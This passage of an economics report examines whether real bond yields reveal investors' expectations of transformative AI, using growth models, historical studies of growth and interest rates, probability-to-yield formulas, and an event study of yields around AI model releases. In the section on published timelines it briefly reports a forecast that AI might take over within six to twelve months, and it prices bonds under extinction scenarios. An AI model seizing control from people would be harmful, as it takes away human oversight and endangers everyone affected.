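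GATE's settings imply interest rates, though the model doesn't produce them. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub notes that, apart from the benefits of research that spill over to others, the planner's choices match those of a market in which people can trade and insure freely. The Ramsey rule should therefore roughly estimate the rates such a market would need. If consumption per person grew by 12% a year, the real rate would be about 22%. At 23% growth it would be about 38%.

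In GATE, real rates and investment are both very high. The high rate doesn't stop the boom, because it reflects how much the new capital earns. The planner invests this much despite being more impatient than the households in the earlier examples, so impatience alone would not prevent a boom if returns were as large as GATE assumes.

This is weaker evidence about real companies, because the planner doesn't have to persuade lenders, can't go bankrupt, and acts for a single household that both makes the sacrifice and enjoys the gains. Real people would be asked to consume less so that companies they may not own could build data centres. Potlogea and Ho suggest that uncertainty, future regulation and taxes might explain why actual investment is so much lower, but they can't identify the main reason. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the results depend on the assumptions and that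 the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a simpler model in which households choose how much to save and output still becomes infinite in finite time. As data and capital accumulate, AI can do more kinds of work, so a shortage of workers doesn't limit capital as it usually would. A low σ slows growth at any given return under the reversed Ramsey rule, but it can't hold growth down if the return keeps rising. Infinite output is impossible, and the result doesn't show how long the slow early stage would last.

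Models also differ on when AI will need the most capital. GATE's planner invests heavily from the start, when households are still relatively poor and saving is hardest for them. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a model of the economy and the climate in which the best share of output to invest in AI falls at first and rises later. Early investment mostly speeds up research, which becomes less rewarding as new ideas get harder to find. The benefits of automating work build up over decades, and by the time they justify more investment, people are richer and can save more easily. If this pattern is right, the cost of capital would be less of an obstacle in the first years of construction than it is in GATE.

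## Whether higher expected growth has raised real rates in the past

The signal argument works only if long-term real interest rates rise when investors expect faster growth. Economists have looked for this link in data going back to the fourteenth century and disagree about whether it exists. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish find that higher growth forecasts are associated with higher real yields. Four other groups, mostly using much longer histories, find a link that is weak, unstable or negative.

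### Yields and growth forecasts

Chow and colleagues first compared the real yield on inflation-linked government bonds at the end of each year with GDP growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Their data start in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Faster growth tended to follow higher yields.

Ten-year periods that start a year apart have nine years in common, so these data points provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. The US comparison covers growth from 2000 to 2022, which is little more than two separate decades. Ageing populations could also have lowered both yields and growth, without either affecting the other.

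The regressions in Chow and colleagues' November 2023 draft use growth forecasts instead. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a company that collects professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts of GDP, consumption and inflation. Chow and colleagues compared the growth forecasts with ten-year real rates. For 14 countries, they measured real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a larger group, drawn from 89 countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds.

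The table shows the average difference in the real rate, in percentage points, when expected growth is one point higher. The number of observations is in brackets.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (418) | 0.65 (396) | 0.19 (2,036) | 0.19 (1,704) |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 (389) | 0.50 (370) | 0.42 (1,945) | 0.23 (1,636) |
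| Changes over two years | 0.41 (293) | 0.44 (284) | 0.33 (1,546) | 0.28 (1,326) |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 (183) | 0.63 (183) | 0.89 (1,009) | 0.82 (890) |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the results for changes more, because taking changes removes any lasting error in the measurement of a country's real rate. The coefficients for changes average 0.53, but growth forecasts explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in these changes, so most of the movement in real rates had other causes.

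The regressions also can't show that growth expectations caused the changes in real rates. In a recovery, forecasters may raise their growth forecasts just as investors start to expect tighter monetary policy. Chow and colleagues planned to address this with announcements of new patents. If valuable patents raise expected growth and don't affect interest rates in any other way, the response of yields to the announcements would measure the effect of expected growth alone. They write that patent announcements raise both future growth and real interest rates, but the draft gives no estimates, and its section on the test ends with the words "In progress".

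### Adjusting for default risk

Default risk can hide a link between growth and safe interest rates. When a government gets into financial trouble, forecasters expect slower growth and lenders demand higher yields. Chow and colleagues therefore estimate the risk from the price of credit default swaps. If this insurance costs *S* a year and investors would recover a share *R* of their money, the chance of default within *T* years is roughly

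1 − e^(−S·T/(1−R)).

Suppose insurance against default costs 2% a year and investors would recover 60% in a default. The chance of default within ten years is then 39%, or about 4.9% a year. Chow and colleagues subtract that yearly chance from the bond yield.

This seems to subtract too much. Investors who recover 60% lose 40%, so a 4.9% chance of default costs them about 2% a year. An oversized adjustment could by itself create a positive link between expected growth and real rates, because the estimated safe rate would fall whenever a debt crisis reduced growth forecasts. Chow and colleagues report that subtracting the price of the insurance, 2% in this example, gives significant results in the same direction. But they consider some adjustment essential, so their results for emerging economies depend on a rough correction.

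### Longer histories

*The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (Hamilton, Harris and colleagues, 2015) compared US growth with short-term real rates, averaging both over whole business cycles or ten-year periods. Across seven postwar cycles, the correlation was −0.40. Leaving out one short cycle that ended in 1981, when the Federal Reserve was fighting high inflation, changed it to +0.32. With ten-year averages, the correlation was +0.39, but it fell to −0.19 without the years after 2007.

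Hamilton and colleagues found an equally fragile relationship across countries. Countries that grew faster between 1984 and 2014 tended to have higher real rates, but only if Australia was included. They concluded that growth matters less for average real rates than other factors, such as financial regulation and asset bubbles.

*Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2018) examines more than 30 possible influences on short-term US real rates. The table gives some of the paper's correlations, which are based on ten-year averages.

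| Correlation with the real rate | 1890–2016 | 1950–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per person | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| Consumption growth per person | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Growth in total factor productivity | −0.55 | −0.23 |
| Growth in hours worked | 0.31 | 0.81 |

GDP growth has the expected positive correlation with real rates only after 1950, and a different statistical method reduces that correlation from 0.61 to 0.23. Total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital can't explain, is negatively correlated with real rates both before and after 1950. If AI raises growth mainly through productivity, this weakens the argument that real rates would signal transformative AI.

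AI that does people's jobs might instead resemble an increase in the number of workers, and growth in hours worked has the strongest positive correlation in the table. But Lunsford and West suspect that this correlation arises partly because hours reflect the age of the population, and middle-aged people save more than others. AI workers wouldn't reproduce that effect.

In *Why so low for so long?*, Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2019) tested the factors that in theory drive saving and investment, using data from 19 countries from 1870 to 2016, excluding the world wars. Some factors had the expected link with real rates in particular periods, especially the most recent 30 years, but hardly any had a stable one. Large, lasting shifts in real rates coincided with changes in monetary systems, such as the gold standard or inflation targeting.

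Monetary policy could have such lasting effects if people's inflation expectations depend on the inflation they have lived through. According to *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, investors then don't foresee that short-term real rates will return to normal, so long-term real rates move about as much as short-term ones. If that is right, looking at long-term bonds removes less of central banks' influence than standard theory implies.

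*Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311-2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022) covers the longest period and combines data from eight advanced economies. In the table, growth per person is output growth minus population growth.

| Period | Output growth | Growth per person | Long-term real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 0.14% | 0.31% | 11.17% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.48% | 0.19% | 5.87% |
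| 1800–1914 | 2.08% | 1.05% | 3.67% |
| 1914–2021 | 2.99% | 2.18% | 1.14% |

Over seven centuries, real rates fell as growth rose, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if nothing else changes. After removing fluctuations shorter than a century, Rogoff and colleagues estimate a correlation of −0.45 between output growth and real rates. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval from −0.85 to +0.10, because seven centuries contain very few separate observations of a trend that slow.

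### Why the studies disagree

The use of short-term interest rates can explain only part of the disagreement. Hamilton and colleagues use short-term rates, as do Lunsford and West, so central-bank tightening may have weakened the link between growth and real rates in their data. But averaging over ten years removes some of that effect, and neither Borio and colleagues nor Rogoff and colleagues find a reliable positive link when they use long-term rates.

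Backward-looking estimates of expected inflation matter most around the world wars. In Lunsford and West's data, the US real rate falls to −17.7% in 1917 because their model projects wartime inflation into the following year. Lenders may not have expected inflation to stay so high. Governments also held interest rates down during the wars, so these years are a poor test of the effect of growth on real rates. The choice of estimate seems to matter less outside the wars, since Borio and colleagues report that their main finding holds under other ways of estimating expected inflation.

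Default risk makes little difference to the US results, but it could matter a great deal over seven centuries. Early lenders couldn't easily resell their bonds, and the kings and city-states they lent to sometimes refused to pay. Rogoff and colleagues suggest that falling default risk, easier trading and changes in how patient people are may help explain the long decline in real rates. Nobody can measure these factors well enough to say how much of the decline growth could explain.

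Chow and colleagues also use forecasts of growth, while the long histories use actual growth, and this difference may matter more than the others. Investors in 1928 didn't expect the Depression, so the weak growth of the 1930s shows little about how they would have priced bonds if they had seen it coming. Surveys measure expectations much better, but those Chow and colleagues use cover only about 30 years.

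Borio and colleagues also find some links that fit the theory over roughly the same 30 years, but they warn that variables with similar trends can appear related by coincidence. The regressions on changes are less open to this criticism, because a shared downward trend can't explain why real rates rose more when forecasters became more optimistic. On balance, higher expected growth probably has raised long-term real rates in recent decades, but the effect was small enough that other influences could easily hide it.

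### The boom of the late 1990s

The US technology boom is the best recent example of investors becoming much more optimistic about growth. GDP grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000, compared with about 2.6% in the first half of the decade. In January 1997 the Treasury sold its first ten-year TIPS at a real yield of about 3.4%. In January 2000, near the peak in technology shares, it sold new ones at about 4.3%.

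If investors had raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, Chow and colleagues' average coefficient would account for a little over half of the rise in yields. The Federal Reserve had been raising its policy rate since June 1999, which probably explains some of the rise. But the government was running budget surpluses, which should have lowered yields, so the boom may have had a larger effect than the rise suggests.

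Share prices then crashed, and a recession followed in 2001. By January 2005, the yield on new ten-year TIPS had fallen to about 1.7%. Up to one percentage point of that decline may reflect the fall in the TIPS liquidity premium after 2003. Heavy saving in emerging economies also helped hold yields down.

Trend productivity growth kept rising until the mid-2000s, according to Lunsford and West, so weaker productivity can't explain when real rates fell. Hamilton and colleagues report that from the second quarter of 2001 to the end of 2007, GDP growth averaged 2.5% a year while the real policy rate averaged only 0.45%. It would therefore have been wrong to read falling real rates as a sign that the new technology had stopped raising productivity.

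The high yields of 2000 were also a poor forecast of growth. GDP grew by just under 2% a year in the ten years after 1999. At the end of 2012, ten-year TIPS yielded about −0.7%, yet GDP grew by a little over 2% a year over the next decade. Both dates are in Chow and colleagues' US sample, but they are exceptions to the pattern the paper reports.

The theory is about what investors expect, so this doesn't refute it. Investors in 2000 may have expected a decade of fast growth, priced bonds accordingly, and been wrong. Real rates could therefore show what investors believe about AI without being a good guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

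### From a point or two to 30%

The evidence from recent decades comes almost entirely from small changes in expected growth, whereas growth of 30% a year would be about 28 percentage points faster than normal. Chow and colleagues left out cases in which the ten-year growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, to limit the effect of crises. They report that including them doesn't change the direction of the results.

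If the relationship were linear and investors expected the boom to last for the bond's whole life, the lowest coefficient for changes (0.23) would imply a rise of about 6 percentage points in the real rate, the average 15 points, and the highest 28. Even the lowest estimate would raise the thirty-year TIPS yield from 3.28% to almost 10%, more than twice the ten-year yield at the peak of the technology boom. Chow and colleagues argue that a change in growth this large would outweigh the other influences on real rates, which is plausible even if their coefficients are far from exact.

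But the data don't show that the relationship remains linear beyond the range observed. The coefficients come from economies in which most people live on wages and the range of products changes gradually. An AI boom could change both, and either change could weaken the link between expected growth and real rates. The past five centuries don't provide a good test, because growth per person rose by only about two percentage points over that time, and few lenders can have foreseen the rise.

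The historical coefficients could also be too low. A country that expects faster growth can borrow from countries that don't, which limits the rise in its own real rate. Hamilton and colleagues describe a standard model in which a country's natural rate depends on growth abroad as well as at home. If AI raised growth everywhere, borrowing abroad would no longer hold real rates down, so they would rise more.

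History is least helpful for predicting real rates if investors think explosive growth is possible but unlikely. Their expected growth rate over thirty years might then rise by only a percentage point or two. When expected growth has changed by that much in the past, monetary policy and shifts in saving have often moved real rates more than growth has.

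## What present bond yields imply about the chance of transformative AI

A good benchmark for bond yields starts from the probability that transformative AI will arrive and the time the bond has left to run. The Ramsey rule's 31% real rate applies only if investors are sure of 30% growth, and investors can take transformative AI seriously while being far from certain that it will arrive before a bond matures.

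### From a probability to a yield

Suppose a bond is worth nothing to its holder once transformative AI arrives, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has as much as they want. Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives before the bond matures in *h* years, and let the baseline r₀ be the yield the bond would have if nobody expected transformative AI.

With continuous compounding, a bond that pays one unit at maturity would cost e^(−r₀h) without AI. With AI, the payment is worth having only with probability 1 − p, so the price is

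V = (1 − p) · e^(−r₀h).

The yield is −ln(V)/h, which gives

y = r₀ + [−ln(1 − p)]/h.

The second term is the amount the prospect of AI adds to the yield. A 50% chance of arrival halves the price of a bond of any maturity. This adds 6.9 percentage points to the annual yield on a ten-year bond but only 2.3 points on a thirty-year bond, because the buyer's compensation for the risk is spread over more years.

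| Chance of arrival before maturity | Added to 5-year yield | 10-year | 20-year | 30-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 46.1 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 92.1 | 46.1 | 23.0 | 15.4 |

Even if investors were 99% sure of transformative AI by 2056, the thirty-year yield would rise by only about 15 percentage points. Raising it from 3% to 31% would take a probability above 99.9%. This is because a bond's price is an average across possible futures, and nearly all of it comes from those in which AI does not transform the world. If there is a 10% chance of three decades of ordinary growth, the bond is worth at least a tenth of its usual price, so its yield can be at most 7.7 points above the baseline, however fast the economy grows in the other futures.

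A milder boom raises yields less. If 30% growth starts five years before a bond matures and σ = 1, a dollar at maturity is still worth about 30% of what it would have been worth with 2% growth. A 50% chance of such a boom adds 4.3 points to a ten-year yield, rather than 6.9. The milder growth rate matters much less for a thirty-year bond, because a boom that starts ten years from now would last twenty years before the bond matures. A dollar in 2056 would then be worth less than 1% of what it would have been worth with 2% growth.

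### What current yields leave room for

Real yields rose at every maturity in the second half of 2026. The August figures below come from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026), and the December ten-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The December five-year and twenty-year figures are estimates based on the yields of neighbouring maturities.

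| Maturity | 4 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.14% | about 2.8% |
| 10 years | 2.40% | 2.91% |
| 20 years | 2.75% | about 3.1% |
| 30 years | 2.96% | 3.28% |

Turning a yield into a probability requires choosing a baseline. The next table gives the chance of transformative AI that would explain the whole gap between the December yield and each of three possible baselines. The results are approximate, partly because TIPS pay some interest before they mature.

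| Maturity | Baseline of 0% | Baseline of 1% | Baseline of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 years | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 20 years | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| 30 years | 63% | 50% | 32% |

Present yields would fit a 50% chance of arrival within ten years only if the ten-year baseline were about −4%. Ten-year TIPS yielded −0.7% at the end of 2012, when the economy was still recovering from the financial crisis, and it is hard to see why the baseline would be more than three percentage points lower now. If the formula is roughly right, bond investors put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 below 50%.

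The thirty-year yield can't settle the same question for 2056, because the implied chance depends too much on the baseline. A baseline of 1% implies a 50% chance, and it is plausible because thirty-year TIPS averaged only 0.7% in 2022. But a baseline of 3.3% is also plausible, and it implies a chance of zero. The same error in the baseline distorts the estimate more at longer maturities, so Halperin was right to sound less sure about twenty years than about five when he told the Mercatus Center that markets did not foresee explosive growth.

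Inferring the chance of transformative AI from the change in yields, rather than their level, still requires an assumption about what else moved them. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the ten-year real yield averaged 2.04% in May. If AI explained the whole rise since then, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of arrival within ten years by about eight percentage points. That is an upper estimate only if nothing else was pulling yields down.

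Ordinary fluctuations in yields are also large compared with the signal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November. Under the formula, that increase implies a rise of about three percentage points in the ten-year chance of transformative AI. Yields often move this much for reasons unrelated to AI, although a widely read forecast of very rapid AI progress did appear on 10 November.

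Andrews and Farboodi suggest a check that doesn't require a baseline. If two assets pay out on the same date, a rise in the chance that money becomes worthless lowers both prices by the same proportion. Fear of extinction would therefore raise the yields on an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS of the same maturity by the same amount, leaving breakeven inflation unchanged.

Ten-year breakeven inflation changed very little, from 2.23% on 4 August to 2.13% on 3 December. The December figure is the difference between the nominal yield of 5.08% and the TIPS yield of 2.95% in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). The rise in yields therefore passes the check. However, the check can count against AI as an explanation but can't confirm it, because government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could also raise both yields together.

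### What published AI timelines would imply

The forecast of 10 November came from the AI Futures Project, a research group that predicts how quickly AI will advance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they expected an earlier milestone in 2027, when AI systems would do research so well that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. Their most important piece of evidence was the evaluation group METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

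If investors shared this forecast, bond yields would depend on how soon such AI would change the value of money. The first column of yields below assumes a 35–65% probability that bonds become worthless at the end of 2027. The second assumes that the same AI leads to a boom of 30% a year, starting at the end of 2029. Both use a baseline of 2%, and the boom column also uses σ = 1.

| Maturity | Bonds worthless from the end of 2027 | Boom from the end of 2029 | Actual real yield |
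|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 23.5–54.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 years | 10.6–23.0% | 4.9–7.7% | about 2.8% |
| 10 years | 6.3–12.5% | 5.4–9.6% | 2.9% |
| 20 years | 4.2–7.2% | 4.1–7.1% | about 3.1% |
| 30 years | 3.4–5.5% | 3.4–5.5% | 3.3% |

The two-year figure comes from Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese report on the Treasury market for 3 December.

Investors probably don't agree with the AI Futures Project's forecast, because even its most cautious case implies a ten-year yield about twice the actual one. The thirty-year bond alone wouldn't show this disagreement, since the yield implied by that case is almost exactly the actual one.

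Shorter bonds are better for testing short timelines, as long as they mature after the predicted boom begins. If the boom starts three years from now, a two-year bond matures before anyone is richer, and its yield doesn't react at all. Five- and ten-year bonds are the most informative here because they mature soon after the boom starts but leave time for it to affect how much people value money.

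The table understates the yields that someone who expects transformative AI soon should predict, because it assumes that AI will never arrive if it hasn't by the end of 2027. Anyone who gives it even odds by then presumably thinks it very likely by 2036. If the chance of arrival by 2036 were 90% and bonds became worthless on arrival, the ten-year yield would be 25%.

Other forecasters also brought their dates forward in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months. If investors gave a 10% chance to a takeover within a year that would leave bonds worthless, the one-year real yield would rise by more than ten percentage points. The thirty-year yield would rise by 0.4 percentage points, too little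 to distinguish reliably from ordinary fluctuations.

Short-term real yields are slightly lower than long-term ones. They would be far higher if investors expected most of the danger or the boom to come in the next few years. The ten- and thirty-year yields together imply a return of roughly 3.5% a year between 2036 and 2056, compared with 2.9% before then. In the formula, the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving in a given period is the yield for that period minus the baseline. With a baseline of 2%, that chance is about 0.9% a year until 2036 and 1.5% a year from then until 2056.

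The second number should not be taken literally, since the term premium also raises long-term yields. But a large chance of transformative AI before 2030 is consistent with current yields only if the baseline is extraordinary, very low for the next five years and much higher later. The expected path of monetary policy makes such a baseline even less likely. Consumer prices rose by 4.1% in the year to October, according to Lange, and Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reports that money markets fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise its policy rate on 9 December. Tighter policy raises short-term real yields for reasons unrelated to AI, so less of their level could be due to AI.

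### What could hide a belief in transformative AI

Models can't estimate the missing baseline very precisely. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three estimates of the term premium on ten-year Treasuries, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). In all three, higher expected short-term rates explained much of the rise in yields in 2026, but the role of the term premium differed. Even if we knew the term premium, we would still have to work out what short-term rates investors would expect if they had never heard of AI.

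AI could also lower the baseline by frightening the people who buy bonds. Suppose there is a chance *p* that bonds become worthless and a chance *q* that AI halves bond buyers' consumption, compared with what it would otherwise have been. With σ = 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to them in the bad future, so the price of the bond becomes

V = (1 − p + q) · e^(−r₀h).

Each percentage point of *q*, the chance of lost jobs and halved consumption, cancels one point of *p*, the chance of extinction or unlimited wealth. If investors put both chances at 15% before the bond matures, the yield stays at the baseline. With σ = 0.5, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, so a *q* of 5% cancels a *p* of 15%.

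The argument from low yields has a serious weakness, because investors' fears about AI can offset their hopes. With σ = 0.5, a 17% chance of halved consumption could cancel the effect on yields of a 50% chance of transformative AI. For this to happen, the government would have to keep paying its debts in the bad futures, and bond buyers would have to suffer the losses themselves. That second condition is easier to believe of Maresca's workers than of wealthy investors. The hopes and fears would also have to cancel at each maturity. Still, the yields don't rule out a milder version, in which investors think AI matters enormously but disagree about whether it will make them rich or poor.

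### What company spending implies

The managers of the largest technology companies seem far more optimistic about AI than bond investors are, judging by bond yields. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expect roughly twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter point out that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending, and use that risk to work out what growth the companies must expect.

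Wachter and Wachter's model has two sectors, AI and the rest of the economy, and allows for rare booms in which productivity jumps. They infer a 2.7-fold jump from planned investment, then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If at most one can happen each year, there is a 25% chance of no further jump, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Two further jumps would multiply productivity by another 7.3. After those two years, booms are less likely but still possible, with a probability based on the value of the stock market.

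Depending on how many booms occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030, and the AI sector grows to between 8% and 39% of the economy. Long-run expected growth averages about 7% a year, well over twice the US rate in recent decades. If that 7% growth were certain, the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 would give a real rate of 8%. Yet Wachter and Wachter find that the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

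This is because the 7% is an average of very different futures. In a simplified economy, consumption might normally grow by 2% a year, with a 3% chance each year that it jumps to 2.7 times its level. Average growth would then be about 7%, even though growth is only 2% in most years and there is a 40% chance of no jump in thirty years.

If investors were certain of the extra five points of growth, the safe rate would rise by about five points. With a rare jump and ordinary preferences (σ = 1), it rises by only 1.9 points, because the bond is worth just as much as before in the 97% of cases without a jump. The rise falls to 0.3 points with the preferences that Wachter and Wachter use, which keep σ at 1 but make investors more averse to risk (a coefficient of 3 instead of 1). These investors see a year without a jump as the disappointing outcome, so they will pay extra for a bond that pays out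 then.

This effect gets stronger as the boom gets larger. If consumption jumped 100-fold, the safe rate would rise by about three percentage points with ordinary preferences and hardly at all with the more risk-averse ones. The formula for *p* assumes that investors value money in futures without a boom as much as they did before. If the possibility of enormous wealth makes them want more protection against missing out on it, even a large chance of a boom could raise bond yields only slightly.

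Finance economists often use preferences of this kind because they help explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds. Low yields are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider a boom nearly certain, but weaker evidence that they don't consider one likely. The prospect of extinction would still raise yields under these preferences.

### How both readings can be true

Company spending doesn't imply that explosive growth is nearly certain, so it doesn't conflict with bond yields. Even the most optimistic scenario in Wachter and Wachter's range, a cumulative 58 extra percentage points of growth by 2030, comes to about 12 extra points a year over four years. That is less than half of the 30% annual growth in Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI.

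Companies can also justify large investments without expecting the whole economy to change. At Wachter and Wachter's user cost of 40% a year, the $755 billion of investment they project for 2026 has to earn about $300 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of world output. AI companies could earn that by taking business from other companies or by doing work that employers now pay people to do, and economic growth might hardly change.

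Investments in chips and long-term bonds also cover different periods. A chip bought in 2026 has to pay for itself by about 2030, and its owner needs to be right only about demand for computing until then. The buyer of a thirty-year TIPS has to think about the whole economy until 2056.

It is also possible that one group is wrong. A few hundred executives decide how much the five companies invest, and some may be building because they fear losing the market to a competitor. If they are spending too much, the growth expectations that Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending will also be too high. Bond prices combine the views of far more people, though few of them may have thought hard about AI.

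If Wachter and Wachter are right about how investors respond to rare booms, safe bond yields are a poor measure of the optimism behind investment in data centres. In their model, the prospect of a boom mainly affects the equity premium. It raises the safe rate by only half a percentage point, which is less than twice the rise in the ten-year real yield over ten days in November.

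## How bond yields have moved around AI model releases

Short-term changes in real yields are easier to interpret than their level. Nobody knows what the level would be without AI, but that baseline probably doesn't move much over a few weeks. If yields repeatedly moved in the same direction around AI news, the news would be a likely cause. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this pattern around major AI model releases, and they report in the July 2026 version of their paper that yields fell.

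### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi chose four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, because their models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. They included the major updates to each company's main model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This gave them 31 models but 30 dates, because GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

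They then measured how yields changed from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They also tried a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%.

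The windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days come to 1,830 days, but the whole period contains only about 800. A simple average would count many days two or three times, so for their main results Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that tries to divide each day's change in yields among the nearby releases.

For example, xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, three trading days after GPT-5.1 and one day before Gemini 3 Pro. With the shorter window, the regression treats that day's change as

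change in yield = α₀ + α₃ + α₋₁ + noise,

where α₃ is the typical change three trading days after a release and α₋₁ is the typical change one day before. Adding up all the α's, from the start of the window to the end, gives the total change around a typical release.

This method works properly only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. GPT-4 and Grok 1.5 probably didn't matter equally to investors. Andrews and Farboodi accept that it is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

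### Whether the fall could be chance

Bond yields move constantly for reasons unrelated to AI, so 30 dates picked at random might also show a fall. Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to measure how often this happens. They drew 5,000 random lists of 30 trading days, each with the same number of days in each calendar year as the real list, and repeated the calculation for each one. If 100 of the random lists had shown a bigger fall than the real one, the p-value would be about 0.04. This is double the 2% share of lists because an unusually large rise would also have counted. A small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

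The permutation test assumes that companies choose their release dates independently, but a company may hurry out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the real release dates, including their clustering, and shifting the record of bond yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If the fall in yields is connected to the releases, it should be larger when the yields are matched to their true dates than when they are shifted. The test needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it can use only the 22 dates before July 2025. It also assumes that yields behaved in much the same way throughout the period.

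Testing many bonds also raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this by comparing the most extreme result among all their bonds with the most extreme result in each random list. The table shows the corrected p-values and separates the releases after which forecasters expected advanced AI sooner from those after which they expected it later.

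| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, only one of the four results passes the usual 5% threshold. Each test was run on two windows, which raises the chance of a false positive, so Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value from each test. That gives about 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general is suggestive at best.

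### Good and bad news about AI progress

The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to bring good news about the speed of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi identified these using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. The system has to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast date moved earlier in the weeks around it, and as bad news if the date moved later.

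Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases. The two-sided p-value, calculated by doubling the smaller one-sided value, is 0.014 in the permutation test and 0.06 in the time-shift test. The changes around the 13 bad-news releases were small and could easily have been chance.

A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the two rankings. With the 15-day window, yields tended to fall most where the forecast date moved forward most. The correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61, and the corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. With the 30-day window, the correlation was 0.22 and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

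The figure of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence. The test treats the releases as 30 separate observations, but three of them came within a week of each other in November 2025. Their windows mostly overlap, so they will show similar changes in both yields and forecasts.

Another puzzle is that yields didn't rise around the bad-news releases. If investors lower yields when AI progresses faster than they expected, they should raise them when it disappoints. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the 17 good-news ones. But forecasters had already put the chance above 95% by the autumn of 2023, which left little room for later increases, so nearly all of this evidence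 comes from a handful of early models.

### What investors might have learned

One possible explanation is that the releases made investors think extinction or unlimited wealth less likely. If so, ordinary Treasuries and TIPS of the same maturity should have gained equally, leaving breakeven inflation unchanged. Instead, ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS. The change was marginally significant for maturities of nine years and more, and its significance increased with maturity. So a change in those odds can't be the only explanation. Investors may also have expected lower inflation in the long run, or the TIPS liquidity premium may have changed.

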